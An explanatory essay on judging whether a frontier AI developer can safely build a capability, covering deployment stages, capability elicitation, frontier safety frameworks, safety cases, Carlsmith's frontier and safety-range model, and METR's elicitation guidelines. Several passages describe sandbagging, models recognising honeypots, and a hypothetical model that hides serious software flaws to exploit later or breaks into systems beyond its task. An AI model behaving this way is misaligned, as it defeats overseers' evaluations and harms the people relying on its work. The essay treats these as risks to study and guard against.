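# Assessing whether an AI developer can safely build a capability

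## How a frontier model is trained, tested and released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and the leading ones now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Some can find previously unknown flaws in software, which can help maintainers repair a program or help intruders break into it. If a company has just trained such a model, what must be true before anyone can say that the company can safely build it?

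Whether a company can safely build a capability may depend on the stage being assessed. A model can already run code during training, employees may use it months before the public hears of it, and the public will use it after release. A company may be safe at one stage but not another, since a model that does no harm in a sealed test environment may do a great deal on the open internet. In 2025, Joe Carlsmith framed the question as a comparison between a developer's capability frontier, the most capable system it has so far developed or deployed, and its safety range, the most capable system it can develop or deploy safely. Both depend on the stage a model has reached.

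### The stages of a model's life

The stages of training, testing and release often overlap, and some models never reach the later ones. A model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model, so a developer's ability to withdraw it after release depends mostly on where the copies are.

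| Stage | Who has access | Usual safeguards | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The training team | Filtered data, security around the weights | Yes, by deleting the weights |
| Reinforcement learning | The training team | Isolation from outside networks, monitoring, training in refusal | Yes, except for anything the model did outside its environment |
| Capability tests | Staff testers, sometimes outside evaluators | Isolation and monitoring, often with refusals and filters off | As for reinforcement learning |
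| Internal deployment | Employees and the company's own systems | Limits on access, monitoring, often fewer refusals and filters | The company can withdraw the model, but the code and data it produced stay in use |
| Limited release | Chosen partners | Vetting of users, contracts, filters, monitoring | The company can end access, but partners keep what they obtained |
| General release | Customers or the public | Trained refusals, filters, monitoring, account bans | The company can end access, but outputs have spread |
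| Release of the weights | Anyone who downloads them | Filtered data and trained refusals, which users can weaken or remove | No |

In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The main safeguard inside the model at this stage is leaving out data that teaches dangerous skills. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, such filtering can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove useful abilities. For a model meant to find software flaws, that loss seems too great, since the useful and dangerous knowledge are largely the same.

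In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the others. The reward can come from human judgements, which is one way to teach a model to decline harmful requests, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. When the tasks involve programming, a computer may run the code the model writes, so the model can act on real machines before anyone has finished testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment (training a model to behave as intended) and limits on what a system can reach as the safeguards for this period, and adds that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

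Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff and systems use the model for practical work. Definitions differ on whether the term still applies when people outside the company can use the model too. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve it for systems available only within the organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that restriction because it would exclude a model that helps to train its successors but is also available to customers. Their definition depends on whether the model does work that shapes the company's research or infrastructure. This seems the better test for assessing safety, since releasing a model publicly does not reduce what it can access inside the company. A model can also be used internally before its public release.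 *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal study, notes that this appears to have happened with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Employees may use a less restricted model than customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, offered this only as an intuition because outsiders could see so little. Kwon and Casper state it more firmly, citing the "helpful-only" models that companies use in research, which comply with any request. An internal system may also read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the training data of later models, and switching the model off would not undo this damage.

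Release, or external deployment, begins when anyone outside the developer gets access. Many companies start with a small group, which lets them find faults while they still know who the users are. General release exposes the safeguards to far more people, some of them hostile, so companies use several layers of protection. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks on such safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. A company that runs the model on its own computers can correct a weakness for all users at once. But it cannot take back a user's knowledge of a software flaw, or outputs that another developer has already used for distillation, the training of one model to imitate another.

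Once the company publishes the weights, it loses even that control. Users can run the model unobserved, retrain it and remove its refusals. A hosting site can take down its copy, but this mostly hinders casual users. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect without the company choosing to release them, so security matters from the first weeks of pretraining. The report found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

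### What a capability test measures

A capability is what a model can do when someone prompts, equips and trains it well enough to show it. Testers cannot observe this directly, so they set tasks, such as a collection of programs with known flaws, and count how many the model solves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. The score measures performance, and testers must infer competence from it.

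Success on a test is much stronger evidence about a model's capabilities than failure. If a model breaks into a test server, it can do at least that much, which Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call a lower bound in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Failure doesn't set an upper bound, because the model might have succeeded with another prompt, a better tool or further training. Their example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited a common kind of memory flaw in 5 per cent of cases. A project called Naptime then gave the model a new scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts, without changing its weights. The figure rose to 71 per cent with one attempt and 100 per cent with several.

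Capability elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measured and the ability that more elicitation would bring out. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak, that the testers did too little elicitation, or that the model refused the task. A safety-trained model that refuses to attack a server scores zero on that task, however skilled it is.

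For this reason, testers often use a version without trained refusals and switch the filters off. They want to learn what would happen if someone got past the safeguards, and they can't if the safeguards block the test. According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluators who have an unrestrained model, or who can fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrower set of examples), may also find dangerous abilities before attackers do. This advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access, so it depends on keeping the weights secure. The tested model may be the least restrained version that ever exists, so testers have to rely on isolation instead of refusals and filters to prevent harm.

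An open refusal is visible in the test record, but a model might also deliberately underperform without any sign of it, which researchers call sandbagging. The usual proposal for exposing sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on worked solutions, though researchers disagree somewhat about how much this proves. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Cases* that if a model still fails a task after such training, this is strong evidence that it cannot do the task. Barnett and Thiergart deny that evaluations can show the absence of a capability, and object that nobody can supply worked solutions for methods that no human has discovered. The positions are closer than they sound, because Clymer and colleagues limit their claim to the strategies in the training examples. This limit matters a good deal for a model that finds software flaws, because it might come up with a method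 of attack that people have not thought of.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do, such as break into a server, while propensity is what it systematically tends to do, such as break into servers that nobody asked it to touch. Refusing requests is also a propensity. Testers try to isolate capability by removing the model's refusals. A test of the finished product measures capability, propensity and filters together, so any one of them may have contributed little to a good result.

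Propensities can be measured, at least the mild ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents tests for four, including risk aversion and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge, and reports that systems of similar ability performed differently on tasks in ways that their propensities predicted. The method may not work for a disposition that appears only when a system has the chance to do serious harm unnoticed. Testers do set up such chances, called honeypots. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these can reveal bad behaviour, but that passing them doesn't prove a system will behave well, since a capable one might recognise the trap.

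Testing can miss some of a model's abilities, and how much this matters depends on the threat. To assess the risk from a criminal customer, testers need to find only what a person could get the model to do. Low scores are weaker evidence of safety when the concern is the model's own conduct, because the model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

### Thresholds, frameworks and safety cases

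A test result only makes a difference if someone has decided beforehand how to respond to it. Since 2023, several developers have published these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a company will test for severe risks and respond to them. Most frameworks focus on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on autonomous behaviour by AI systems.

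A framework is built around "if-then" commitments. The company defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. It commits to strengthening security, restricting access or stopping if tests show that a model has reached that threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices to make weapons of mass destruction, for which a company might promise tighter security and real-time monitoring. Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so some companies apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Several did so in 2025, when they announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

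A threshold may impose duties only at release, or throughout development, meaning training, testing and internal deployment. The higher of the two levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies throughout development. A threshold for development is harder to apply, because a test at the end of training comes too late to make the training safe. Companies therefore look for precursors, which are lesser abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The time between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be shorter than the interval between tests, or the two may appear together.

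The frameworks' effectiveness also depends on how closely companies follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits and that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The frameworks typically set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power.

A company uses a threshold to decide when it needs stronger safeguards, and a safety case to judge whether the safeguards it has chosen are enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car-making. In the version proposed by Clymer and colleagues, the developer first describes the whole system, including its human reviewers, and the setting in which it will run.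 The developer names the outcomes it must prevent, such as the model's weights leaving the server, and defends its assumptions about the setting. It then examines the parts one by one, then their interactions, to show that the probability of catastrophe over a fixed period stays below a limit, such as 0.1 per cent.

The argument can take four forms. The developer may claim that the system is unable to cause the outcome, that control measures would stop it, that the system is trustworthy and would not do it, or, for much more advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Our imagined company probably can't make the first claim, at least for serious cyberattacks, because its model can find the flaws that such attacks need. It has to rely on control, trustworthiness or both. In a control argument, the developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model will try their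 best to cause a catastrophe. A red team, whose members play the attackers, then tests whether the safeguards hold. Because the safeguards and possible attackers differ from one stage to the next, an argument that covers fifty employees on an isolated network does not carry over to a public launch. Clymer and colleagues wrote their framework for decisions about deployment, including internal deployment, and suggest that developers could adapt it to decisions about whether to continue training.

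A known weakness of safety cases is that the party writing the argument wants it to succeed. After the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that evaluators would focus on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer write a safety case, independent experts write a risk case, and a regulator weigh the two.

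## Carlsmith's model of what a developer can safely build

A safety case covers one system in one setting, so a sound argument for last year's model may not hold for this year's. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, described how a developer's systems can become too capable for the developer to keep safe. The essay is part of a series on the alignment problem, which for him is the problem of getting the benefits of extremely capable AI without losing control of it. He calls his description a toy model because he simplified it on purpose. For anyone judging a real company, the factors he left out matter about as much as those he included.

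### The capability frontier and the safety range

Carlsmith puts all AI systems on a single scale of power. The scale covers both what a system can do and what its surroundings let it do, so connecting a model to the internet moves it up the scale without changing its weights. A developer's capability frontier is how far up the scale it has developed or deployed systems so far, and its safety range extends as far up as it could develop or deploy them safely. The aim is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

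Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 10, and our imagined company has built a system at 6 and could safely handle one at 7. If it builds an 8, it has left its safety range even if nothing goes wrong, because the range concerns risk, and a company can be lucky for years. The range also depends on how much risk one accepts. Carlsmith notes that safety isn't all or nothing, and that the toy model works with any standard, such as a chosen probability of failure. A company that accepts a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe has a longer range than one that accepts 1 in 10,000, even if both have the same models and safeguards. So two people who agree on every fact about a company could still disagree about whether it is inside its range, because they accept different levels of risk.

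Carlsmith uses "safe" mainly to mean safe from loss of control, in which AI systems take power that nobody meant to give them. He says the toy model also extends to milder misbehaviour and to other risks that grow with capability. Assessing an AI model that finds software flaws requires that extension, because a criminal customer could use it to do serious harm even if it did only what the customer asked.

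The range depends partly on factors outside anyone's control, which Carlsmith calls the problem profile. These include which kinds of training tend to produce systems that scheme against their developers, and how much performance a company gives up if it keeps a system's reasoning readable. On an easy problem profile, even a careless company has a long range, and someone who thinks AI development is safe by default might not put an upper limit on it at all. The range is much harder to observe than the frontier because a company has to judge what would happen with systems it hasn't built yet. For the frontier, it knows which systems it has built, though its tests may understate what they can do.

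Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* briefly defines three "security factors" that help keep the frontier within the range. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It includes better control over a system's motivations, tighter limits on what the system can reach, and work on the outside world, such as repairing software that a rogue system might attack. Safety progress extends the range and makes a given level of capability cheaper to develop safely, which matters because companies are more likely to skip expensive safeguards. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a step in development would be. It includes capability tests and safety cases. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it, whether through a company's own caution, agreements between companies or enforced rules.

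Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime, which gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak torch to find it (risk evaluation), and they need the discipline to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint). They can also walk around a slimy patch, as a developer might avoid one dangerous kind of system and build another.

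The factors can partly replace one another. A company with enough restraint could stay safe without any safety progress by building nothing more powerful, and it would seldom need to hold back if its safety progress were fast enough. Risk evaluation is harder to replace, because a company that doesn't know the limit of what it can safely build can't tell when to stop or whether its safeguards have kept up.

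### What the toy model leaves out

In a footnote, Carlsmith lists the complications that he set aside. There are eight, and he ends the list with "etc". Applied to a company like ours, they come to this:

- Capability has many dimensions. A model can be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at biology, so the company may be inside its range in one field and outside it in another.
- Keeping a system safe differs from eliciting its abilities, that is, getting it to do useful work.
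- Development differs from deployment.
- A developer that can build a system safely may still choose an unsafe way of building it.
- There are different probabilities of failure, and each one that a developer might accept gives a different range.
- Misbehaviour varies in severity. A system that tampers with one experiment has done something wrong, but it is a long way from taking over a data centre.
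- Risks from different developers can interact. One company's model might publish a flaw that another company's model then uses to get out of its test environment.
- People can mean different things when they say that a developer is "able" to do something safely.

Some of these barely weaken the toy model. With many dimensions of capability, the safety range becomes a region rather than a segment of a line, and the company has to stay out of the unsafe parts. Carlsmith thinks the toy model extends to this case quite naturally, and it seems to, although a company may no longer have a single most powerful system.

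The difference between development and deployment causes more trouble, because Carlsmith writes "developed/deployed" in one definition and "develop/deploy" in the other. A reader could therefore compare a frontier for one stage with a range for another. Suppose our company has trained a system at 8, which is safe on an isolated network, but could not safely release anything above 6. If we measure the frontier by what the company has developed and the range by what it could safely deploy, the company is two steps outside its range. If we use development for both, it is inside. A fair comparison uses the same stage for both, so a developer has one frontier and one range for training, another pair for internal use and another for release.

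### Safety and the elicitation of benefits

The difference between safety and elicitation goes back to the first essay in the series, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, where Carlsmith starts with two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they are the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means getting access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which is AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. Benefits requires only access, so people who could use such a system to cure cancer but decide not to have still achieved it.

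For Carlsmith, solving the alignment problem means reaching both goals and meeting two further conditions, Creation and Elicitation. Creation is building superintelligent AI agents. Elicitation is becoming able to draw out their main beneficial capabilities safely, which he measures by how well a system would perform if it were trying its hardest to do the task in the desired way. In his terms, people who never build such agents have avoided the problem. People who build them and stay safe, but can use them only for a narrow set of tasks such as mathematics, or only in very restrictive environments, have handled it. Both outcomes are compatible with Benefits, because narrower AI systems or enhanced human thinking might supply much of the same help.

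Carlsmith writes about superintelligence, but the same distinction applies to a less capable system, such as our company's model for finding software flaws. Safety and usefulness can combine in four ways.

The best result is a model that is safe and useful. For example, it finds flaws in a hospital's software, reports them to the software's maintainers, and leaves other systems alone even when it could break into them.

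The company could also make the model safe but useless, for instance by sealing it on a server where it never sees real code. Slowness can make a model nearly as useless. Carlsmith distinguishes what it takes to create a safe system from what it takes to use one, and gives the example of a safety method that makes a system run a thousand times more slowly. That system would still be safe, but few people could wait for it. Uselessness is usually a matter of degree, and a company with a safe model that isn't useful enough will be tempted to loosen one restriction after another.

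A useful but unsafe model finds and reports the flaws it was meant to find, but occasionally also breaks into a system nobody asked it to touch. The company may be slow to notice, since the useful work continues and customers are satisfied. This doesn't count as successful elicitation under Carlsmith's wording, which requires that the developer be able to draw out the abilities *safely*. Describing such a model requires separating how well it works from how safely it works.

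In the worst combination, the model is neither safe nor useful. For example, it might report only the trivial flaws, withhold the serious ones and later exploit them. Staff might conclude from its poor results that the model is weak and therefore harmless, and relax the safeguards.

### Does safety leave room to retry?

In a later essay on giving AI systems safe motivations, Carlsmith argues that elicitation becomes much easier once safety is secure. A developer that relies on a system's good motivations gives the system opportunities to cause a catastrophe and trusts it to reject them. The developer can't test this directly, because the test would itself risk a catastrophe, and there is no second attempt after a full loss of control. Failures of elicitation are easier to recover from. If the system writes bad code, the staff can change its instructions or training and try again. So once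 a developer has made sure that the system can't or won't take a catastrophic option, the developer can learn how to elicit its capabilities by trial and error.

Carlsmith also describes an opposing pressure in the same essay. A system kept in a closed environment only has to be safe in that environment. To get more useful work from a system, a developer has to give it more access to the real world, and the safeguards then have to cover more situations.

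Together, these two points make the claim depend on which situations the developer has secured. Retrying is harmless if the developer has secured every situation that later attempts will create, but by then it has already done most of the difficult work. If it has secured only the situations the system has met so far, the next attempt may fall outside them. Suppose our company has shown that its model is safe on an isolated network, but the model finds few flaws there because it can't download the other software that a program needs to run. The obvious remedy is to connect the model to the internet, which the safety argument did not cover.

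Retrying also requires someone to notice the failure. A tester can run the program to see whether a flaw the model reported is real, but hardly anyone can check the model's claim that no serious flaws are left. Carlsmith counts the difficulty of evaluating a system's work among the main obstacles to safety, and it seems to be as great an obstacle here.

A model can be safe in Carlsmith's sense and still cause serious failures. For example, a model that never seeks power can write a faulty software fix that shuts down a hospital's records system. The hospital can restore the records and the company can learn from the mistake, so trial and error still works to some extent, though patients might be harmed in the process.

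The most serious exception is safety research, much of which Carlsmith hopes AI systems will do. If a system does this research badly and nobody notices, the company will overestimate its safety range and may build its next system outside that range. A failure of elicitation would then have caused a failure of safety, after which Carlsmith says we can't try again. His claim holds up best where people can check the results and where each new attempt stays in a setting that the safety argument already covers. He adds caveats about relying on retries and doesn't claim that elicitation will succeed without effort.

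### Two senses of elicitation

Carlsmith uses "elicitation" to mean the elicitation of benefits, which concerns whether a developer can put a model's ability to use. This differs from the capability elicitation that testers do.

| | Capability elicitation | Elicitation of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out the most that a model can do | To get the main useful work out of it safely |
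| Safeguards | Testers often switch them off | The developer keeps whatever safety requires |
| Success | One convincing demonstration can be enough | The model has to perform dependably in ordinary use |
| Result of failure | The developer underestimates the model, and perhaps the danger | People lose some or all of the benefits |

A company can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose testers remove the trained refusals from our model and it breaks into a practice server on the fortieth attempt. This is a clear success as capability elicitation because it proves that the model has the ability, but it doesn't give a hospital a tool it can rely on. The reverse can also happen. Testers may never find a model's most dangerous ability, while customers still get good results from the model because they haven't needed that ability.

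A trained refusal matters for a different reason in each sense. It hides a capability from a tester, and it denies a benefit to a software maintainer who wants to find flaws in her own program, though it may also protect everyone else.

Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms, defeats both kinds of elicitation, because testers record too low a score and users get too little work. Carlsmith discusses it as one way a system might fail to do work it is capable of, as part of a wider strategy for gaining power. But poor work doesn't prove sandbagging. Carlsmith also mentions more ordinary causes, such as too little training data of the right kind, and points out that developers already struggle to get dependably good behaviour from models that are capable of it, even when the failures are easy to see.

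Eliciting an ability in testing can be evidence about eliciting it in daily work, and vice versa. If further training brings out an ability in a test, the company learns that the ability was there to elicit, although it may not yet know how to get it safely in daily work. If customers get more out of a model than the testers did, the company has found an elicitation gap and should probably reconsider where it placed its capability frontier.

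Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety research, risk evaluation and restraint enormously, but still can't disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent it. His broader strategy requires testers to find out whether a system is in this zone, which takes capability elicitation. Reaching the zone does little good unless people can also get the system to do the safety work. Carlsmith isn't sure that such a zone exists, or that anyone could stay in it for long. He also concedes that people are right to distrust a plan to race towards the danger and brake at the last moment.

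### What a developer could do and what it would do

The toy model met a sharp objection in the comments on *AI for AI safety*, from a reader whom Carlsmith addresses as John. The reader accepted a single scale of capability as a reasonable simplification, and accepted that the capability frontier follows from it. He was more doubtful about the safety range, since the safety of a system depends on a great deal besides its capability. The most capable system that a company "could" safely deploy might mean at least three things:

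- the most capable system that it could deploy safely if it did everything right by the best current understanding;
- the most capable system that it could deploy safely given how well its people can realistically coordinate;
- the most capable system that it can in fact attempt, and in fact survive.

What a developer can safely build could differ widely between ideal practice, realistic coordination and its actual conduct. Under ideal practice, a company isolates its test network, reads every log and stops when it finds something odd. Under realistic coordination, it has two thousand employees, and the team running the tests believes another team has checked the network. In its actual conduct, the company also has a launch date to meet, and a manager approves logs that nobody has read.

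The reader added that no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field, or ever will. He offered no evidence for this, though it is easy to believe. Large organisations can still succeed in new fields. Carlsmith mentions the moon landing as a complex project that worked on its first safety-critical attempt. NASA had not done everything right, since three astronauts had died in a fire during a ground test two and a half years earlier. The landing succeeded because there was enough margin for the mistakes people made, and a developer's safety range should include a similar margin.

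Carlsmith replied that his footnote already mentions the difference between what a developer can deploy safely and what it would do in practice. He had tried more complicated versions of the toy model and decided against them, because every such model gives up some subtlety for simplicity. This is a fair defence of a toy model meant to sort strategies, but it doesn't settle which of the three readings "safety range" should have. The footnote also addresses only the possibility that a developer may *choose* an unsafe method. The reader was also worried about a company that chooses the safe method and fails to carry it out, which, unlike the first problem, couldn't be fixed by its leaders changing their minds.

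The reader also doubted whether it makes sense to treat the frontier and the range as separate quantities, since one could just as well describe a developer by the average of the two and the difference between them. He wrote that separating them would be justified if they were mostly independent, or if most of the things people do affected only one of them, and he thought both conditions were probably false. Carlsmith answered that the two are not independent, but that he finds it natural to think of risk as rising with the frontier and of safety as having to keep up. He wasn't sure he understood the proposed alternatives or what they would improve.

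The reader seems right that the frontier and the range move together. Carlsmith describes two feedback loops that both start with capable AI systems. In one, these systems help build more capable ones, which pushes the frontier out. In the other, they help with safety research, risk evaluation and restraint, which extends the range or slows the frontier. If our company uses its newest model both to write training code and to look for holes in its own test network, one advance moves both the frontier and the range. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can also affect both, since it may make a system safer but less capable.

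It is reasonable to measure Carlsmith's frontier and range separately when describing a company today, even though they depend on each other. The difference between them would tell a company how much further it can safely advance, which is probably the most urgent thing to know, but not how bad an accident would be. A developer with a frontier of 3 and a range of 5 can advance as far as one with a frontier of 8 and a range of 10, but the second developer's accident is likely to be much worse. The two quantities also have different remedies, since stopping a training run holds back the frontier, while better isolation extends the range. Anyone who forecasts how the two will change, however, should not treat them as independent.

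### A formula for "can" and "would"

A little notation, which neither Carlsmith nor his critic uses, makes the difference between "can" and "would" more precise. Let r(c, s, p) be the risk a developer runs, meaning the probability of some specified harm over a fixed period. The risk depends on the system's capability c, the stage s the system has reached (such as testing or release), and the developer's practice p, which includes both the safeguards and how carefully people apply them. Let t be the tolerance, the level the risk has to stay below.

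A developer **can** safely handle capability c at stage s if at least one practice available to it keeps the risk below the tolerance:

r(c, s, p) < t for some available p.

To say what the developer **would** do, we need the probability q(p) that it will follow each practice. It would handle the capability safely if the average risk, weighted by these probabilities, is below the tolerance:

Σ q(p) × r(c, s, p) < t.

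Take some invented numbers. The tolerance is 1 per cent. Under good practice, releasing the model carries a risk of 0.5 per cent. If there is a lapse, such as a filter that somebody switched off for maintenance and forgot about, the risk is 10 per cent. The chance of a lapse is 20 per cent. The expected risk is then

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 0.4% + 2% = 2.4%.

Good practice keeps the risk from releasing the model at half the tolerance, so the developer can release it safely. But the expected risk is more than twice the tolerance, so the developer would not release it safely.

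The company's actual risk is either 0.5 or 10 per cent, depending on whether the filter is on. Somebody who has to decide beforehand, such as a board member or a regulator, doesn't know which it will be, so they should use 2.4 per cent. Someone who later learns that the filter was off should use 10 per cent.

An average can never be lower than the smallest number in it, so for the same stage and tolerance, the range of what a developer would do safely never extends beyond the range of what it can do safely, and may end much earlier. Suppose that for a less capable model the risk is 0.1 per cent under good practice and 2 per cent under a lapse. With the same 20 per cent chance of a lapse, the expected risk is 0.48 per cent, and the company both can and would release that model safely. The company can also release the more capable model safely, but that model's expected risk exceeds the tolerance.

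The critic's three readings fit into the same notation. Under the first, p can be any practice that the best current understanding allows. Under the second, p is limited to practices that this particular organisation could follow, which is a smaller set, so the range is the same or shorter. The third uses the average. Our good practice, with its 0.5 per cent risk, belongs under the second reading if the company could carry it out.

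The answer can also depend on the stage of development. If the company keeps the same model on an isolated test network, a lapse might carry a risk of 1 per cent instead of 10, because a second barrier still separates the model from the outside world. Even if the risk under good practice stays at 0.5 per cent, the expected risk falls to 0.6 per cent, so the company would safely test the model even though it would not safely release it.

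To bring the risk of release below 1 per cent, the company could make lapses rarer, but it would have to cut them from one release in five to about one in nineteen. It could add a backup safeguard that limits the damage, so that the risk under a lapse falls from 10 per cent to below 3 per cent. Or it could check for lapses before each release and call the release off whenever it finds one, in which case it would have to catch more than seven in ten. Improving its good practice wouldn't be enough, because lapses would still contribute 2 per cent even if the risk under good practice fell from 0.5 per cent to zero. In Carlsmith's terms, the backup safeguard is safety progress, while the checking takes risk evaluation to find the lapse and restraint to call off the release.

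These figures are for a single release, and developers make many. Carlsmith points out that each further step into dangerous situations is a separate "try", even after the first has gone well. If a company made ten such releases, each with an independent 2.4 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 22 per cent. At 0.5 per cent each, it would be about 5 per cent.

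Nobody knows these probabilities precisely. Lapses are more likely when staff are in a hurry, which may well be when a company has its most capable model and a competitor close behind. Companies also publish the safeguards they intend to use but seldom publish how often they fail to use them, so outsiders tend to know more about the safeguards than about the lapses.

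## How measured capability rises with testing effort

The formula for "can" and "would" treats a system's capability as known. In practice, a company estimates it from tests, and the estimate tends to rise with the effort put into testing. In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an early attempt to measure this rise, *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements*. Its researchers built agents on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4. An agent is a model inside a scaffold that lets it run commands and work through a task in many steps. They tested the agents on tasks meant to measure how well an AI system can work on its own.

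OpenAI's later post-training of GPT-4 raised the agents' score by about 26 percentage points, roughly as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR's work on the agents added about 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant.

In METR's figures, the largest gain from elicitation is about equal to the gain from a change of model generation, and the gain from agent work is much smaller. At least one later summary overstates this result. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) says METR showed that differences in elicitation matter much more than differences between model versions.

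The two gains also came from different people. Only someone who holds the weights can give a model more post-training, while an outside tester with a few weeks can usually change only the prompts, tools and scaffold. If our company sends testers an early version of its model to get their results in time, our later training may add more ability than the testers could have found. But a scaffold can add far more than 8 points, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo in the Naptime project. The elicitation gap varies with the model, the task and the kind of work, so a figure from one experiment predicts the next one poorly.

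### METR's guidelines and the safety margin

Alongside the experiment, METR published guidelines for capability elicitation. In these guidelines, testers begin with a development set, a small group of tasks that resemble the real test but don't count towards the score. They can try prompts and tools on these tasks as often as they like. Doing this on the test itself would tune the agent to its particular questions.

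The next step is basic elicitation, in which testers get a version of the model that doesn't refuse, check that it can follow instructions and use its tools, and choose a scaffold. The choices in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new measurements, include simple research scaffolds and the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

The agent will still fail some tasks, and the testers read the records to find out why. METR calls a failure spurious if a modest amount of further work would probably fix it, as when the agent types a command in the wrong format or gives up early. A real failure is one where the agent doesn't understand how a program works and never comes close to finding the flaw in it. The testers fix as many spurious failures as they can and leave the real ones alone.

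Testers must judge whether a failure reflects a real limit on an agent's capability or a fixable problem with the test setup. An agent that loses track of its plan halfway through a task may look incapable, but a scaffold that makes it write the plan down first may fix the problem. A company that hopes for a low score has a motive to treat such a failure as a real limit.

After choosing a setup, the testers run the agent on a larger set of tasks not used for tuning. METR runs the agent six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, then checks whether it cheated or ran out of budget. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. If spurious failures are common in this final test, the testers have overfitted the agent to the development set, and its score is too low.

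Finally, they add a safety margin to allow for ability that better methods will bring out after the test. Suppose our company has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can break into 40 of 100 practice servers. Its new model breaks into 20. The testers read the 80 failures, judge 10 of them spurious and count those as successes, which gives a score of 30.

| Margin | Score with margin | Decision at a threshold of 40 |
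|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Ordinary safeguards |
| 8 points, METR's gain from agent work | 38 | Ordinary safeguards |
| 26 points, the gain from OpenAI's post-training | 56 | Stronger safeguards |

The right margin depends on what people can do to the model before the next test. A margin of 8 points might be enough if customers can only write prompts and build scaffolds, but 26 is safer if the company plans to keep training the model. Both figures are only guesses here because they come from old models and other tasks.

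A company that tests more often can use a smaller margin. If better methods add 4 points a month, testing every three months requires a margin of 12, which raises the score to 42, above the threshold. Testing every two months requires a margin of 8, which keeps the score below the threshold at 38. This works only if the company can still tighten its safeguards when a new test gives a higher score.

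### The harness

Gains from the scaffold, or harness, haven't disappeared as models have improved. For example, our company's model might find 60 of 100 planted flaws with a standard harness that doesn't favour any developer, but 90 with the company's own harness, which controls what stays in the model's context during a long task.

The lower figure is the right one for comparing the model with a rival's, because both models can run in the standard harness, but the higher figure better reflects what the model can do. A safety tester with only the standard harness would have missed a third of the flaws the model can find.

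In a controlled comparison, the choice of scaffold affected some models' scores much more than others'. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between thinking and acting. In another, it writes a full plan before it starts. The third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The 28-point difference excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, which may explain part of the effect.

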